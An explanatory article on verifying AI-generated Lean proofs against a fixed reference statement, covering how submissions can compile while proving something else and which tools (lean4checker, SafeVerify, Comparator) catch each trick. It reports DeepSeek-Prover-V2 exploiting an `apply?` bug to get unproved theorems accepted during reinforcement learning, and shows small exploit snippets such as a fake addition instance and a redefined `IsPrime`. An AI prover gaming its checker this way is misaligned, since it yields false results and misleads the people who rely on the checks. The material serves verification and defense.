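# Checking machine-generated Lean proofs against a fixed reference theorem statement

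## What Lean checks and why the statement needs a separate reference

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. Most formalized mathematics in Lean builds on Mathlib, a large community library. Users write definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and a small program called the kernel checks each proof. A reader who trusts the kernel does not have to read the proof. This makes Lean attractive for AI-written proofs, which can be thousands of lines long and tedious to check by hand.

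The Lean kernel checks a proof against the statement given in the same file, without access to the theorem the reader had in mind. A file from an untrusted source can therefore compile without an error and show the expected formula while proving something else, so the reader still has to find out which theorem the kernel accepted.

One way to guard against this is to keep a trusted copy of the theorem, usually without its proof, in a file that the proof's author cannot change. This copy is the reference statement, and the untrusted code offered as its proof is the submission. Comparing the two requires care because the text of a Lean theorem alone does not determine its meaning.

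### One theorem, from text to compiled file

Here is a very small theorem with its proof:

```lean
theorem two_add_three : 2 + 3 = 5 := Eq.refl _
```

Lean reads a file one command at a time, as the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* explains. It parses each command, expands any shorthand notation, and elaborates the result, translating it into a fully explicit term of Lean's core logic. The kernel checks that term. Lean then processes the next command using any definitions, notation and settings that earlier commands introduced.

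Kyle Miller explained how Lean elaborates this same equation when he answered a beginner's question in the chat thread *Eq.refl synthesised terms* (Pocock, 2023). The elaborator first works out from the statement that the numerals are natural numbers, Lean's type `Nat`, and that `+` is addition on that type. It then turns to the proof. `Eq.refl a` proves `a = a`, and the underscore leaves the elaborator to find `a`. Matching `a = a` against `2 + 3 = 5` sets `a` to `2 + 3`. The elaborator then checks that `2 + 3` and `5` are the same by computing both sides. The finished proof term is `@Eq.refl Nat (2 + 3)`.

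Lean then passes the pair to the kernel. In Lean, a theorem's statement is the type of its proof, so checking a proof means checking types. The kernel infers that the proof term has type `2 + 3 = 2 + 3` and tests whether this agrees, up to computation, with the type the theorem declares. The types agree, so Lean adds the theorem to the environment, its collection of all the constants (named definitions, theorems, axioms and inductive types) known at that point. When Lean has finished the whole file, it writes the additions to a .olean file in the same layout they have in memory, so that other files can load them directly.

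### The statement is a tree of constants

Damiano Testa, in the same thread, printed the explicit term behind `2 + 3 = 5`. Slightly condensed, it looks like this:

```
Eq
├─ Nat
├─ HAdd.hAdd
│  ├─ Nat, Nat, Nat        (types of the two inputs and the output)
│  ├─ instHAdd
│  │  ├─ Nat
│  │  └─ instAddNat        (which addition to use)
│  ├─ OfNat.ofNat … 2
│  └─ OfNat.ofNat … 3
└─ OfNat.ofNat … 5
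```

Lean turns five symbols of source text into a tree with seven different constants, including `instOfNatNat`, which it inserts for each numeral. None of those names appears in the source.

Each constant in the tree is only a name. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online book about the kernel, gives the example of a theorem about a function `plusOne`. The theorem's type refers to `plusOne`, and the kernel looks up the definition in the environment when it needs it. So the tree above has a definite meaning only together with the definition of `instAddNat`, the definition of `Nat.add` beneath that, and any further definitions these depend on. Two environments could contain identical trees for `two_add_three` but different definitions of `instAddNat`, and a comparison can detect this only if it also checks the definitions of all the constants the tree depends on, directly or indirectly.

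`instAddNat` is an instance, a registered definition that Lean selects automatically to give meaning to a symbol such as `+` or `≤` on a given type. When several instances fit, Lean tries them in order of declared priority, starting with the most recent when priorities are equal, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Instance Synthesis*. An instance inside a definition takes precedence over a global one. The manual demonstrates this with a global instance that adds pairs of numbers componentwise and a function that introduces its own instance, under which every sum is (0, 0). Adding (1, 2) and (5, 2) with that function gives (0, 0). Lean stops at the first instance that works because its design assumes that any other would be as good. Library authors write instances to fit that assumption, but the author of a submission doesn't have to.

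Two terms can count as "the same" in more than one sense, and a checker has to pick one:

- Syntactic equality means that two explicit terms are the same tree, constant for constant. `2+3` and `(2 + 3)` are syntactically equal, since spacing and parentheses disappear in elaboration.
- Definitional equality means that the kernel can turn two terms into each other by unfolding definitions and computing. The natural numbers `2 + 3` and `5` are definitionally equal and have different trees.

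The real numbers `2 + 3` and `5` are not even definitionally equal, as Kevin Buzzard pointed out to Pocock, so someone has to prove that they are equal. Eric Wieser added that this is a choice of the library, which hides the implementation of real addition from the kernel. For natural numbers the two are definitionally equal, and because the kernel works with definitional equality, it will accept a proof of `5 = 5` where the declared theorem is `2 + 3 = 5`. This doesn't affect soundness, but a checker that compares statements has to choose between definitional and syntactic equality. The syntactic test is stricter and can reject a submission only because Lean found the same addition operation through different instances.

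### Axioms, sorry and code that runs during compilation

An axiom is a constant that the kernel accepts without proof. The kernel checks only that its type is well formed, so anyone can declare a false axiom. Lean's documentation lists seven standard axioms, of which three belong to ordinary mathematics. `propext` makes two propositions equal when each implies the other. `Classical.choice` produces an element of any nonempty type. `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal in the quotient. Many proofs need all three axioms, but some need none, such as the proof of `1 + 1 = 2` in a collection of examples by Colboubrani (2025).

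The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof or definition. Lean accepts it with a warning and records it as a use of the axiom `sorryAx`. It marks a gap in a submission, but it is intentional in a reference file, which states a theorem without proving it.

Tactics, the commands people usually use to write proofs, are metaprograms written in Lean that run during compilation and build terms. The Lean Language Reference points out that a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of Lean as a whole, because the kernel checks whatever term the tactic produces. But metaprograms can also read and write files, redefine notation, change how later commands elaborate, and use low-level functions to add a constant to the environment without a kernel check.

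Replay addresses that last trick. A replay tool takes the constants stored in a .olean file and sends them through a kernel again, starting from an environment that the submission has not modified, so any constant that skipped the kernel the first time is now checked. Replay does not catch redefined notation, because Lean has already translated the notation into an expression tree by the time the .olean file exists, and that tree is valid.

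### Three questions about a proof

Checking a proof against a reference statement raises three separate questions: whether the proof is valid, whether it proves the formal statement in the reference file, and whether that statement expresses what its author meant.

The kernel checks whether a proof is valid. It does not, on its own, check whether the submitted theorem is the one in the reference file. That check is also mechanical, but it needs the second file so that the two statements' expression trees, and the constants they depend on, can be compared. No mechanical check can settle whether the statement means what was intended. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* states that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the intended statement.

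The Lean community's guidelines, *Did you prove it?*, list ways a Lean file can seem to prove a theorem without doing so. A beginner can define and name the proposition `2 + 2 = 5` and mistake the definition for a proof. Someone can prove a complicated formula named `TheRiemannHypothesis` that is not the Riemann Hypothesis, or override the natural numbers and prove what looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. A good reference file exposes the overridden natural numbers because its own copy of the theorem refers to the standard ones. It won't catch the misnamed Riemann Hypothesis if whoever wrote it made the same mistake.

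Pollack consistency is an established notion that concerns whether a reader can be misled about what a system has proved. *Type Checking in Lean 4* takes it from a 2012 article by Freek Wiedijk and concedes that a minimal type checker does not protect readers from being misled. An adversary can redefine a dependency so deep that no referee will look at it, or use Unicode characters that resemble the expected ones, while every declaration remains logically sound.

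### Honest and malicious submissions

How much checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. The Lean Language Reference divides submissions into honest and malicious ones. Honest code is meant to produce a valid proof. It may contain mistakes and bugs, even in its tactics, but nothing that clearly serves only to get around the system, such as the option that turns off the kernel check. Malicious code is written to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the machine. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs in this category.

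The manual's classification seems right even for a language model with no intent to deceive, because training can lead it to the same flaws an attacker would exploit. Jason Rute, a researcher in machine learning for theorem proving, explained how in a thread on the Lean community's chat server, *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025). Developers train many provers by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each proof that the checker accepts. Such a model tries millions of things, and if one of them happens to trigger a bug that lets a bad proof through, training reinforces it. Rute's example was a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that had picked up such a bug from ordinary tactics. The pseudonymous developer of SafeVerify, an early tool for comparing submissions with a reference file, replied that with enough exploration a model is likely to find whatever flaw the checker has.

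### What the ordinary checks establish

The manual lists its checks in order of strength, starting with the blue double ticks that every Lean user sees beside theorems in the editor. The ticks mean that the theorem's statement elaborated successfully and that the kernel accepted a proof of it. A clean run of `lake build`, the command that compiles a project, gives the same assurance. Both are relative to whatever definitions, notation and instances the file and its imports contain. The ticks also appear when the theorem relies on an earlier lemma that contains `sorry`.

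The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or through other theorems. For ordinary mathematics, the list should contain nothing outside the standard three. If `sorryAx` appears, the theorem or something it depends on is unfinished. A name containing `_native` means that the proof relies on the output of compiled code, and any other name is a custom axiom. The submission's metaprograms can alter the command's behaviour, because it runs in the same Lean session that has just executed them. The command has also had bugs. Thomas Zhu reported in Rute's thread that in Lean 4.19.0 the underlying function silently ignored constants missing from the kernel's copy of the environment, so it could miss their axioms.

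The replay tool, lean4checker, is the strongest of the ordinary checks. It has come with every Lean release since version 4.28.0 under the name `leanchecker`, according to Lean's *Deprecated*, the notice on the tool's old repository. By default, it takes the imports as given and replays only the module's own constants. With the flag `--fresh`, it also replays the imports, all on a single thread, which can be much slower. It catches theorems that a metaprogram added without the kernel checking them. It uses Lean's own kernel, so it can't protect against a kernel bug. It also reads .olean files without validating their format, which an attacker could exploit with a corrupt file.

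All three checks take only the submission as input, so none of them can compare its theorem with a trusted copy. Rute showed that two lines of code, one of them a false instance of addition, yield a theorem that displays as `1 + 0 = 0` and passes all three checks. In the same discussion, Mario Carneiro, who wrote the standard account of Lean's type theory, pointed out that checking whether a .olean file is well formed is not enough on its own, because the file could be empty.

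The Lean Language Reference now recommends Comparator for any proof that might be malicious. Comparator is a tool from the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, and it takes a reference file as well as the submission. An earlier edition of the manual recommended it only for high-risk cases, such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards. The current edition adds unaligned AI to those cases. Both editions class unreviewed AI proofs as malicious, so the current recommendation covers all of them.

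### Rute's proposal for an official checker

In May 2025 no such tool had official support. Two prototypes existed, SafeVerify and an autograder by Rob Lewis, and Rute proposed that Lean adopt something like them. The tool he described would recheck exported proof terms in a trusted kernel, as lean4checker does. It would report the axioms behind each declaration without relying on `#print axioms`, and it would compare the submission with a reference term by looking up the same name in both and checking that their types are the same. Someone other than the prover would write that reference, test it extensively and, ideally, inspect it as an explicit term.

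Rute listed three uses for such a tool, from easiest to hardest. In the first, the theorem is fixed and the submission may add new lemmas, definitions and metaprograms. In the second, the reference file leaves a definition open as well as a proof, as when a competition problem asks for an answer. The third is a large project with known gaps, where the tool should confirm that a new proof uses the existing `sorry` lemmas and adds no others. He wrote that the first use alone would already be very helpful.

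His requirements for official support were ambitious, as he admitted:

- The Lean FRO maintains the tool, and it is the canonical way to check correctness.
- A specification exists, so that other people can write their own versions, including a formally verified one within Lean4Lean, Carneiro's reimplementation of the kernel in Lean.
- No tactic, macro or other user code can fool it. It may reject a few correct proofs that it cannot handle, but it must never accept a wrong one.
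- If it does accept a theorem whose type does not match, or one that uses an extra axiom, the developers treat this as seriously as a bug in the kernel.

Chris Bailey doubted that one tool could serve everyone. He argued that replaying a whole environment suits a high-profile result but is too slow for a training loop or an automatic grader. Rute agreed that full replay is slow and suggested levels of checking, with quick checks first and full replay for final results.

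Carneiro objected to the design because Lean is poor at handling two environments when neither extends the other, and because a submission could "prove" a theorem stated with `sorry` by citing the unproved version. He preferred to define the statement as a proposition, say `RiemannHypothesis`, and have the kernel check whether the submitted theorem has that type, which needs almost no new machinery. Rute answered that people do not pose problems to AI models or students in that form, and that it becomes awkward when the submission must also supply a definition. Carneiro agreed that it was not great, particularly for definitions that are generic over universe levels, Lean's hierarchy of types. He also thought it would be hard to write a formal specification for SafeVerify that would convince a sceptic that a pass implies a proved theorem.

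By October 2025 the Lean FRO was building its own verifier, which became Comparator. Its developer, Henrik Böving, answered questions in a second thread, *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025). He said that Lean4checker "has no concept of a challenge", his word for the reference file. Rute wondered whether software could extract such a file from a long AI-written development, so that a person would only have to read a short statement. Böving called that an easy trap, because his tool assumes that the reference file is trustworthy under all circumstances. Rute expected that many reference files would contain mistakes and that many proofs would come without a reference file.

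## How a submission can compile and prove a different statement

A submission that compiles can depart from its reference in four places:

- The theorem's statement elaborates to a different tree.
- The tree is the same, but a definition it depends on has a different body.
- The statement matches completely, but the proof assumes something beyond the three standard axioms.
- The compiled file has no theorem of the required name, or has one that the kernel never checked.

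*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) makes much the same distinctions for its benchmark, in which AI systems try to prove or disprove open conjectures in Lean. Some departures from the reference statement take deliberate effort, but others can happen by accident, when a model copies the theorem correctly but adds a line above it that changes what it states.

### An instance that changes the meaning of `+`

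In Rute's two-line example, shown here with new names, the text of the theorem looks ordinary and the line above it does the damage:

```lean
local instance fakeAddNat : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem bad_sum : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The first line registers a new instance of addition on the natural numbers that uses multiplication (`Nat.mul`) as its operation. The word `local` limits the registration to the current file or section. Lean tries the most recent instance first, so the theorem is about 1 × 0, which is 0. The tactic `rfl` can prove an equation by computing both sides, so it succeeds here.

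These are the explicit terms for the two readings, with the numerals abbreviated:

```
reference:   @Eq Nat (@HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (@instHAdd Nat instAddNat) 1 0) 0
submission:  @Eq Nat (@HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (@instHAdd Nat fakeAddNat) 1 0) 0

differs in:  instAddNat (reference), fakeAddNat (submission)
```

Only the marked constant differs. The statement is false with the standard `instAddNat` and true with the submission's `fakeAddNat`. Lean normally leaves instances out when it prints a term, so `#check bad_sum` and `#print bad_sum` both display `1 + 0 = 0`. The `pp.explicit` setting makes Lean print the instances, but in a realistic statement the reader would have to find one wrong name among dozens.

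A comparison with the reference rejects this submission because the two names differ. A test for definitional equality would reject it too, since the left-hand sides compute to 1 and 0.

Without a reference, a checker can only look for suspicious code. *LeanParanoia*, which works this way, rejects source text containing phrases such as `local instance` and `local notation` by default. Banning `local instance` alone would not be enough, because `bad_sum` means the same thing if the submission omits `local`. The ban would also reject honest files, since local instances have legitimate uses. The documentation states that the tool cannot guarantee soundness and recommends validating critical proofs with a checker that takes a reference.

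### Notation, namespaces and variables

Notation can change the tree in the same way. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a long thread on the Lean chat server, David Xu posted a file that redefines the text `Real.sqrt` so that Lean elaborates it to `id`, the function that returns its input unchanged. The file then "proves" `2 = Real.sqrt 2` by `rfl`. SafeVerify's developer used the tool to compare this file with a reference file containing the same theorem with the normal square root. SafeVerify reported that the submitted theorem had the type `2 = id 2` and rejected it. The developer credited the design of lean4checker, on which SafeVerify builds, but the log shows that the replay finished without an error, so it was the comparison of types that caught the problem. A macro, which rewrites one piece of syntax into another before elaboration, can have the same effect with less code.

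Namespaces can also change a statement's meaning, even when no definition changes. Mathlib has both `Nat.sqrt`, which rounds the square root of a natural number down, and `Real.sqrt`, for real numbers. The command `open` lets a file use the short name `sqrt`. The theorem `sqrt 2 = 1` is true after `open Nat` but false after `open Real`. A model can easily make this mistake by accident if it writes its own header for a theorem copied from somewhere else. The miniF2F solution that Xu quoted from DeepSeek's release opens five namespaces, including `Nat` and `Real`.

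Rute was also worried about variables. The `variable` command declares something once for use in many theorems, and Lean can add it to a theorem as an extra hypothesis:

```lean
variable (h : 1 + 0 = 0)
include h
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := h
```

The last line looks like a proof of `1 + 0 = 0`, but the theorem that Lean stores has the type `1 + 0 = 0 → 1 + 0 = 0`. Current versions of Lean need the `include` line to add a variable that doesn't appear in the statement. Older versions, including the 4.9.0 that DeepSeek used, added any variable that appeared in the proof, so editing the proof could change the theorem.

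A submission can also state an easier theorem. It might add the hypothesis `n > 100`, or require only one example where the reference requires infinitely many. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026), which describes a cloud service for checking and manipulating Lean proofs, lists restated theorems among the common failures of AI-generated proofs. A person comparing the two statements can spot this kind of change, but an automatic pipeline that only checks whether the file compiles will miss it.

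For each of these departures, a program that compares trees finds only that the two types are unequal. A person has to read the explicit terms to learn whether the model cheated, weakened the theorem or used a different header.

### A definition that changes under the same name

Comparing the theorem's tree is not enough if the reference file has definitions of its own. Suppose it contains this:

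```lean
def IsPrime (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  2 ≤ n ∧ ∀ m, m ∣ n → m = 1 ∨ m = n

theorem twin_primes :
    ∀ k, ∃ p, k < p ∧ IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime (p + 2) := sorry
```

The theorem is the twin prime conjecture: beyond every number `k` there is a prime `p` such that `p + 2` is also prime. Now suppose the submission contains this:

```lean
def IsPrime (_ : Nat) : Prop := True

theorem twin_primes :
    ∀ k, ∃ p, k < p ∧ IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime (p + 2) :=
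  fun k => ⟨k + 1, Nat.lt_add_one k, trivial, trivial⟩
```

Under the new definition every number is prime, so the proof can use `k + 1` for `p`. The two versions of `twin_primes` have the same tree because both refer to `IsPrime` only by name. `IsPrime` also has the same type in both files, a function from natural numbers to propositions, and differs only in its body.

This change is harder to see than Rute's, because it wouldn't show up even if you printed every implicit argument of the theorem. The judge has to compare the bodies of `IsPrime` and everything it depends on, since the submission could leave `IsPrime` alone and change a helper function. Adamczewski and Bloom rely on Comparator, which requires every declaration the statement depends on to be identical to the trusted version.

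Lean won't declare a constant whose name is already in use, so a submission that imports Mathlib cannot redefine Mathlib's `Nat.Prime`. It could instead omit the import and define its own `Nat.Prime`, or include an altered copy of Mathlib, which is a reason to build the submission against libraries the judge controls.

### Extra axioms

A submission can declare an axiom with the same content as the theorem and cite it as the proof, so its statement still matches the reference exactly. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) warn in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that if a benchmark's own environment contains an axiom that implies the answer, any solver can cite it. They recommend forbidding axioms in problem files and in everything those files import.

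A submission can also declare the theorem as an axiom, with the right name and type but no proof. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences, uses SafeVerify to check submissions. SafeVerify requires each declaration in the reference to reappear with the same name, type and kind, so an axiom cannot replace a theorem. It also rejects any axiom other than Lean's three standard ones.

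Checking axioms against a permitted list catches unfinished proofs that a search for `sorryAx` would miss. In *Silent sorry* (Dillies, 2025), a Lean user asked how to build unfinished projects without a warning at every `sorry`. Tomas Skrivan suggested declaring a custom axiom that proves anything and a macro that turns the word `sorry` into a use of that axiom. The purpose was convenience, not deception, but unfinished proofs in such a file compile without the usual warning, and `sorryAx` never appears in the axiom listing. The custom axiom appears there instead, under a name that a search for `sorryAx` would not match.

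Banning words in the source is an even weaker check. Hatfield (2026), in *zero-trust AI benchmark*, described a test of AI systems on 297 formalized conjectures that banned 19 words, treated warnings as errors and listed each proof's axioms. After other users pointed to Comparator, Hatfield conceded that the pipeline didn't cover redefinitions or changed statements. The benchmark's one reported success, on a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, was a trivial upper bound, already in the literature, that the source collection had wrongly labelled as open. Comparing the submission with the reference statement would not have caught this error, because it was on the reference side.

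### Missing and unchecked theorems

A file can compile without the required theorem because of a simple mistake. The model may have renamed the theorem, or proved a variant called `twin_primes'` and left out the original. The file still builds because Lean doesn't check for a particular theorem name. The omission can also be deliberate. In *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors* (Zhu, 2025), Kim Morrison remarked that one could easily write a macro that makes the `theorem` command do nothing. Lean would then accept `theorem false : False := trivial` and add nothing to the environment.

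Replay doesn't help here, because a file with no theorems passes.

A submission can also try to bypass the kernel or attack the compiler and the checking program. Guarding against this requires replaying the proof through the kernel, running the submission in isolation, and sometimes checking the proof with a second kernel.

### The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 case

In the best-known case of a missing theorem, ordinary tactics inside a proof caused the problem. In April 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover available in versions with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) reports that in each round of reinforcement learning, the model wrote 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 problems. A proof received a reward of 1 if it verified as correct and 0 otherwise. In an earlier stage, the researchers used proofs that Lean had accepted to train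 the next model.

Ren and colleagues reported that the larger model solved 49 of 658 problems in PutnamBench, a set of formalized problems from a university mathematics competition. The smaller model solved 13 that the larger one had missed. They found this surprising and looked at the proofs. The smaller model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that converts cardinal numbers to natural numbers, but the larger model did not. They presented this as a skill the smaller model had discovered through reinforcement learning.

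The paper's appendix includes two of these proofs. The day after Jiang started the thread about the release, Wang Jingting noticed that both used `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing else of substance. `apply?` is a search tactic that looks through the library for lemmas that might help with the current goal and prints suggestions. It is not meant to appear in a finished proof unless it finds a lemma that closes the goal.

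Zhu worked out what had happened. Four things had to combine in Lean 4.9.0:

1. When `apply?` found no lemma that finished the goal, it closed the goal with a `sorry` so that the user could keep working.
2. It marked this `sorry` as synthetic. Lean uses synthetic placeholders after it has reported an error, and hides later messages that contain one, to spare the user a cascade of complaints about the same mistake. But `apply?` hadn't reported an error first.
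3. The proof mentioned a universe level that did not occur in the theorem's statement. `Cardinal.toNat` was a way to introduce one, because cardinals exist at every level and nothing in the proof said which to use. Lean treated this as an error and stopped before sending the theorem to the kernel.
4. The error message contained the synthetic `sorry`, so Lean hid it. The usual warning about `sorry` belongs to a later step, which Lean never reached.

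The resulting file compiled without errors or warnings, but it defined no theorem. Zhu confirmed that `lake build` succeeded even with the flag that turns warnings into failures, and that lean4checker also reported success. The kernel was not at fault. Morrison reduced the bug to a tiny "proof" of `False`, and any later attempt to use it failed because no such theorem existed. Lean 4.13.0 restored the missing error message. Zhu then found a variant that still worked in then-current versions, and the developers fixed it for 4.20.0.

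*DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) reviews the checks that DeepSeek could have used. Neither a build nor lean4checker would have caught the bug. `#print axioms` would have, but only through an error saying that the theorem did not exist. Rob Lewis's autograder, which compares a student's file with a reference, also caught it. The autograder reported a missing declaration on Lean 4.9.0 and a `sorry` on 4.15.0, where Lean does add the theorem.

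Accounts differ on whether Comparator would help with such a bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that it does not address this one, but Böving, its developer, had told Rute that it does cover theorems that vanish, because it reads the compiled output and relies only on what is there. Böving's account seems right to the extent that a missing theorem cannot match a reference. SafeVerify uses the same kind of lookup, and when its developer adapted it to Lean 4.9.0 and ran it on DeepSeek's published proofs, it rejected the bad one as "not found in submission".

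### How much the bug affected the results

The effect on the headline results was small. DeepSeek had published 439 proofs for miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly school-level competition problems, and only one of them used `apply?`. That proof was in the validation set, so the main score of 88.9% on the test set was unaffected. SafeVerify accepted the other 438, although one needed a machine with more memory. The developer had made the reference files by replacing DeepSeek's proofs with `sorry`. This is risky in general, because a false instance above a theorem would be copied into the reference. It was reasonable here if, as the developer assumed, the model had written only what came after each statement.

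George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, checked the larger model's 49 proofs with SafeVerify, and all passed. He then read the formal statements and found that two were much easier than the problems they were meant to express. DeepSeek tried again with corrected statements, and the score became 47 of 657.

A revised version of the paper, discussed in Jiang's thread in August 2025, acknowledged that the smaller model had used the bug to pass several of the 13 extra problems, but described the behaviour as absent from the larger model. SafeVerify's developer doubted this. The bad miniF2F proof had disappeared from the published archive, and one entry in the larger model's results had dropped from 18 of 18 to 17 of 18, so the larger model had probably produced at least that proof.

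Because of this problem, *Prover Agent* (2025) took its DeepSeek figures from the revised paper. The model's weights did not change, so it continued to produce such proofs after the discovery. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a proof attempt by the 7-billion-parameter model that tries two ordinary tactics and falls back on `apply?` when they fail. The attempt compiled and passed a scan for the word `sorry`, but an axiom listing showed `sorryAx`, so in this case the theorem had entered the environment with a gap in its proof.

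### What it implied for reinforcement learning

The case is decent evidence that a prover can learn to exploit its checker, though it doesn't show how strongly training rewarded the trick. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of the model, said that version's checker relied on Lean's warning messages and that the new version probably used the same mechanism. He had never seen `apply?` in the previous version's proofs. The new model also paired `apply?` with `Cardinal.toNat`, which was an odd choice for these problems but exactly what was needed to trigger the bug. On the other hand, the trick could have "solved" almost any problem, yet the model rarely used it, which surprised Rute. Another participant guessed that DeepSeek had stopped training before the model came to rely on the trick.

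Rute argued that a subtle flaw may be worse for a developer than a blatant one. If a model learned to switch off the kernel check, it would soon do so for every problem, and training would collapse. The developers would probably notice and never release the model. But a model can keep exploiting a flaw that works only in unusual proofs, and the exploit can end up in its published results.

Before this bug, people had generally believed that a theorem could bypass the kernel's check or be changed only if the submission put metaprogramming code before it. If so, a lab could protect itself by supplying everything up to the start of the proof and letting the model write only the rest. That does prevent most of the departures above, including altered instances, new notation and redefined constants. It would not have prevented this bug, because `apply?` and `Cardinal.toNat` were both inside the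 proof. Rute worried that the next such bug might involve a powerful, commonly used tactic and might change the theorem instead of dropping it. A person reading the proof would be unlikely to notice the change.

SafeVerify's developer concluded in Rute's to-do thread that labs should use the safest checker they can in the training loop, because fixing the model afterwards takes more resources than running the slower checks. Checking only the final results keeps bad proofs out of the published score, but the model will already have learned from every bad proof that earned a reward.

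### Which checks catch which departures

The table assumes that the judge looks up the theorem's axioms by its name in the reference file. The last column covers only the comparison of names, kinds, types and definitions, which SafeVerify and Comparator combine with an axiom check and replay.

| Departure | Clean build | Axiom listing | Replay | Comparison with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
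| Altered instance, notation or namespace | Passes | Passes | Passes | Rejects: different tree |
| Added hypothesis or weakened statement | Passes | Passes | Passes | Rejects: different tree |
| Redefined constant with the same name | Passes | Passes | Passes | Rejects only if it also compares definitions |
| `sorry` in the proof | Passes with a warning | Shows `sorryAx` | Passes | Passes: the statement matches |
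| Custom axiom cited in the proof | Passes | Shows the axiom | Passes | Passes: the statement matches |
| Renamed theorem | Passes | Reports an unknown name | Passes | Rejects: name missing |
| Theorem that never entered the environment (DeepSeek, Lean 4.9.0) | Passes | Reports an unknown name | Passes | Rejects: name missing |
| False theorem added without a kernel check | Passes | Can pass | Rejects | Passes: the statement matches |

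## Writing and reviewing the reference statement

A checker that compares a submission with a reference file doesn't check whether the reference itself is correct. If the reference misstates the theorem, a submission can match it exactly and still prove the wrong thing, and running the proof through extra kernels won't catch the error. The Lean Language Reference lists this among the risks that remain after its strictest check. In the chat thread *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), Boris Alexeev, who has used AI to formalize solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, says he thinks such "misformalization" is the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat.

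### How reference statements go wrong

The simplest mistake is a false statement. Kevin Buzzard's example, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. With the variables renamed and reordered, it reads:

```lean
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ x y z : ℕ, x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

In Lean, `ℕ` includes 0, so `x = y = z = 0` with `n = 3` is a counterexample. The definition still compiles because Lean allows definitions of false propositions. This kind of mistake can't produce a false success, since nobody can prove the statement, so the only harm is that provers waste time on it.

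Statements that are too weak are more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes one written to mislead on purpose. It resembles the even Goldbach conjecture, here in the form that every even number from 6 up is the sum of two odd primes. In essence, it looks like this:

```lean
∀ n : ℕ, 6 ≤ n → Even n →
  ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧ q ≠ 2 ∧ p + q - n = 0
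```

A faithful version would end in `p + q = n`. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero (`6 - 20` is `0`), so the last condition only requires `p + q` to be at most `n`. The primes 3 and 3 therefore work for every `n`. The formal statement is true, so all six kernel checks in Comparator Live, a service that runs Comparator, correctly accepted the proof under Lean 4.36.0. In a separate check with exact integers, 3 + 3 differed from the target in 999,997 of 999,998 cases.

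The same thing has happened by accident. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved a weaker form of Erdős Problem 124 than Erdős had intended. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, nobody noticed the misformalization until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also looked for such defects in five published benchmarks. They wrote static checkers, Lean programs that search statements for known hazards, and ran them on 13 released versions with 10,318 problems in total. The checkers reported 4,833 findings. The largest group, 1,518, concerned division where nothing guarantees that the divisor is nonzero (Lean defines division by zero as zero). Another 796 concerned subtraction of natural numbers, the operation behind the Goldbach example.

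The total number of findings, even divided by the number of problems, can't be read as an error rate, because the versions include forks of the same benchmark, so the same problem can count several times, and many findings are false alarms. When a language model reviewed the warnings for one benchmark, ProverBench, it reduced them from 427 to 277 without dropping any confirmed defect. Only 398 of all the findings come with mechanical certification, such as a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses contradict each other, and half of those concern axioms in ProverBench. The audit is good evidence that defects are common enough to affect scores, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of their frequency.

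Correcting reference statements can raise or lower provers' scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 problems whose original statements were unprovable, and two provers solved none of them. After the researchers corrected the statements, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. In the ProofNet benchmark, where some statements were too weak, corrections lowered the pass rates.

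A reference can also state a true and interesting theorem that is not the paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code never state the paper's main theorem in Lean. OpenAI had not said that they did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI keeps this file in a folder named `ComparatorChallenges`. A proof that passed a check against this file would verify the corollary, but a careless reader could think it verified the conjecture.

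### Who writes the file and what it may import

In proposing an official checker, Rute asked for a reference statement written independently of the solution. This is easiest for a well-known conjecture, because people can write and discuss the file before anyone claims a proof. In the thread on standards, Timothy Chow thought it was considerably harder for an ordinary lemma in a preprint. Even with a cooperative author, the average referee will struggle to tell whether the Lean theorem matches the written one.

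In lean-eval, Lean's own benchmark, contributors write each trusted statement once, in a shared module, and submit it for review. A small file beside it records the title, the submitter and the statement's revision number, and can also include notes, a source and a sketch of the informal proof. Software then generates a separate workspace for each problem, with the reference file, Comparator's configuration and a fixed bridge file that connects the solver's theorem to the one Comparator checks. Solvers write only in their own files, and their proofs may import several libraries that the problem statements may not.

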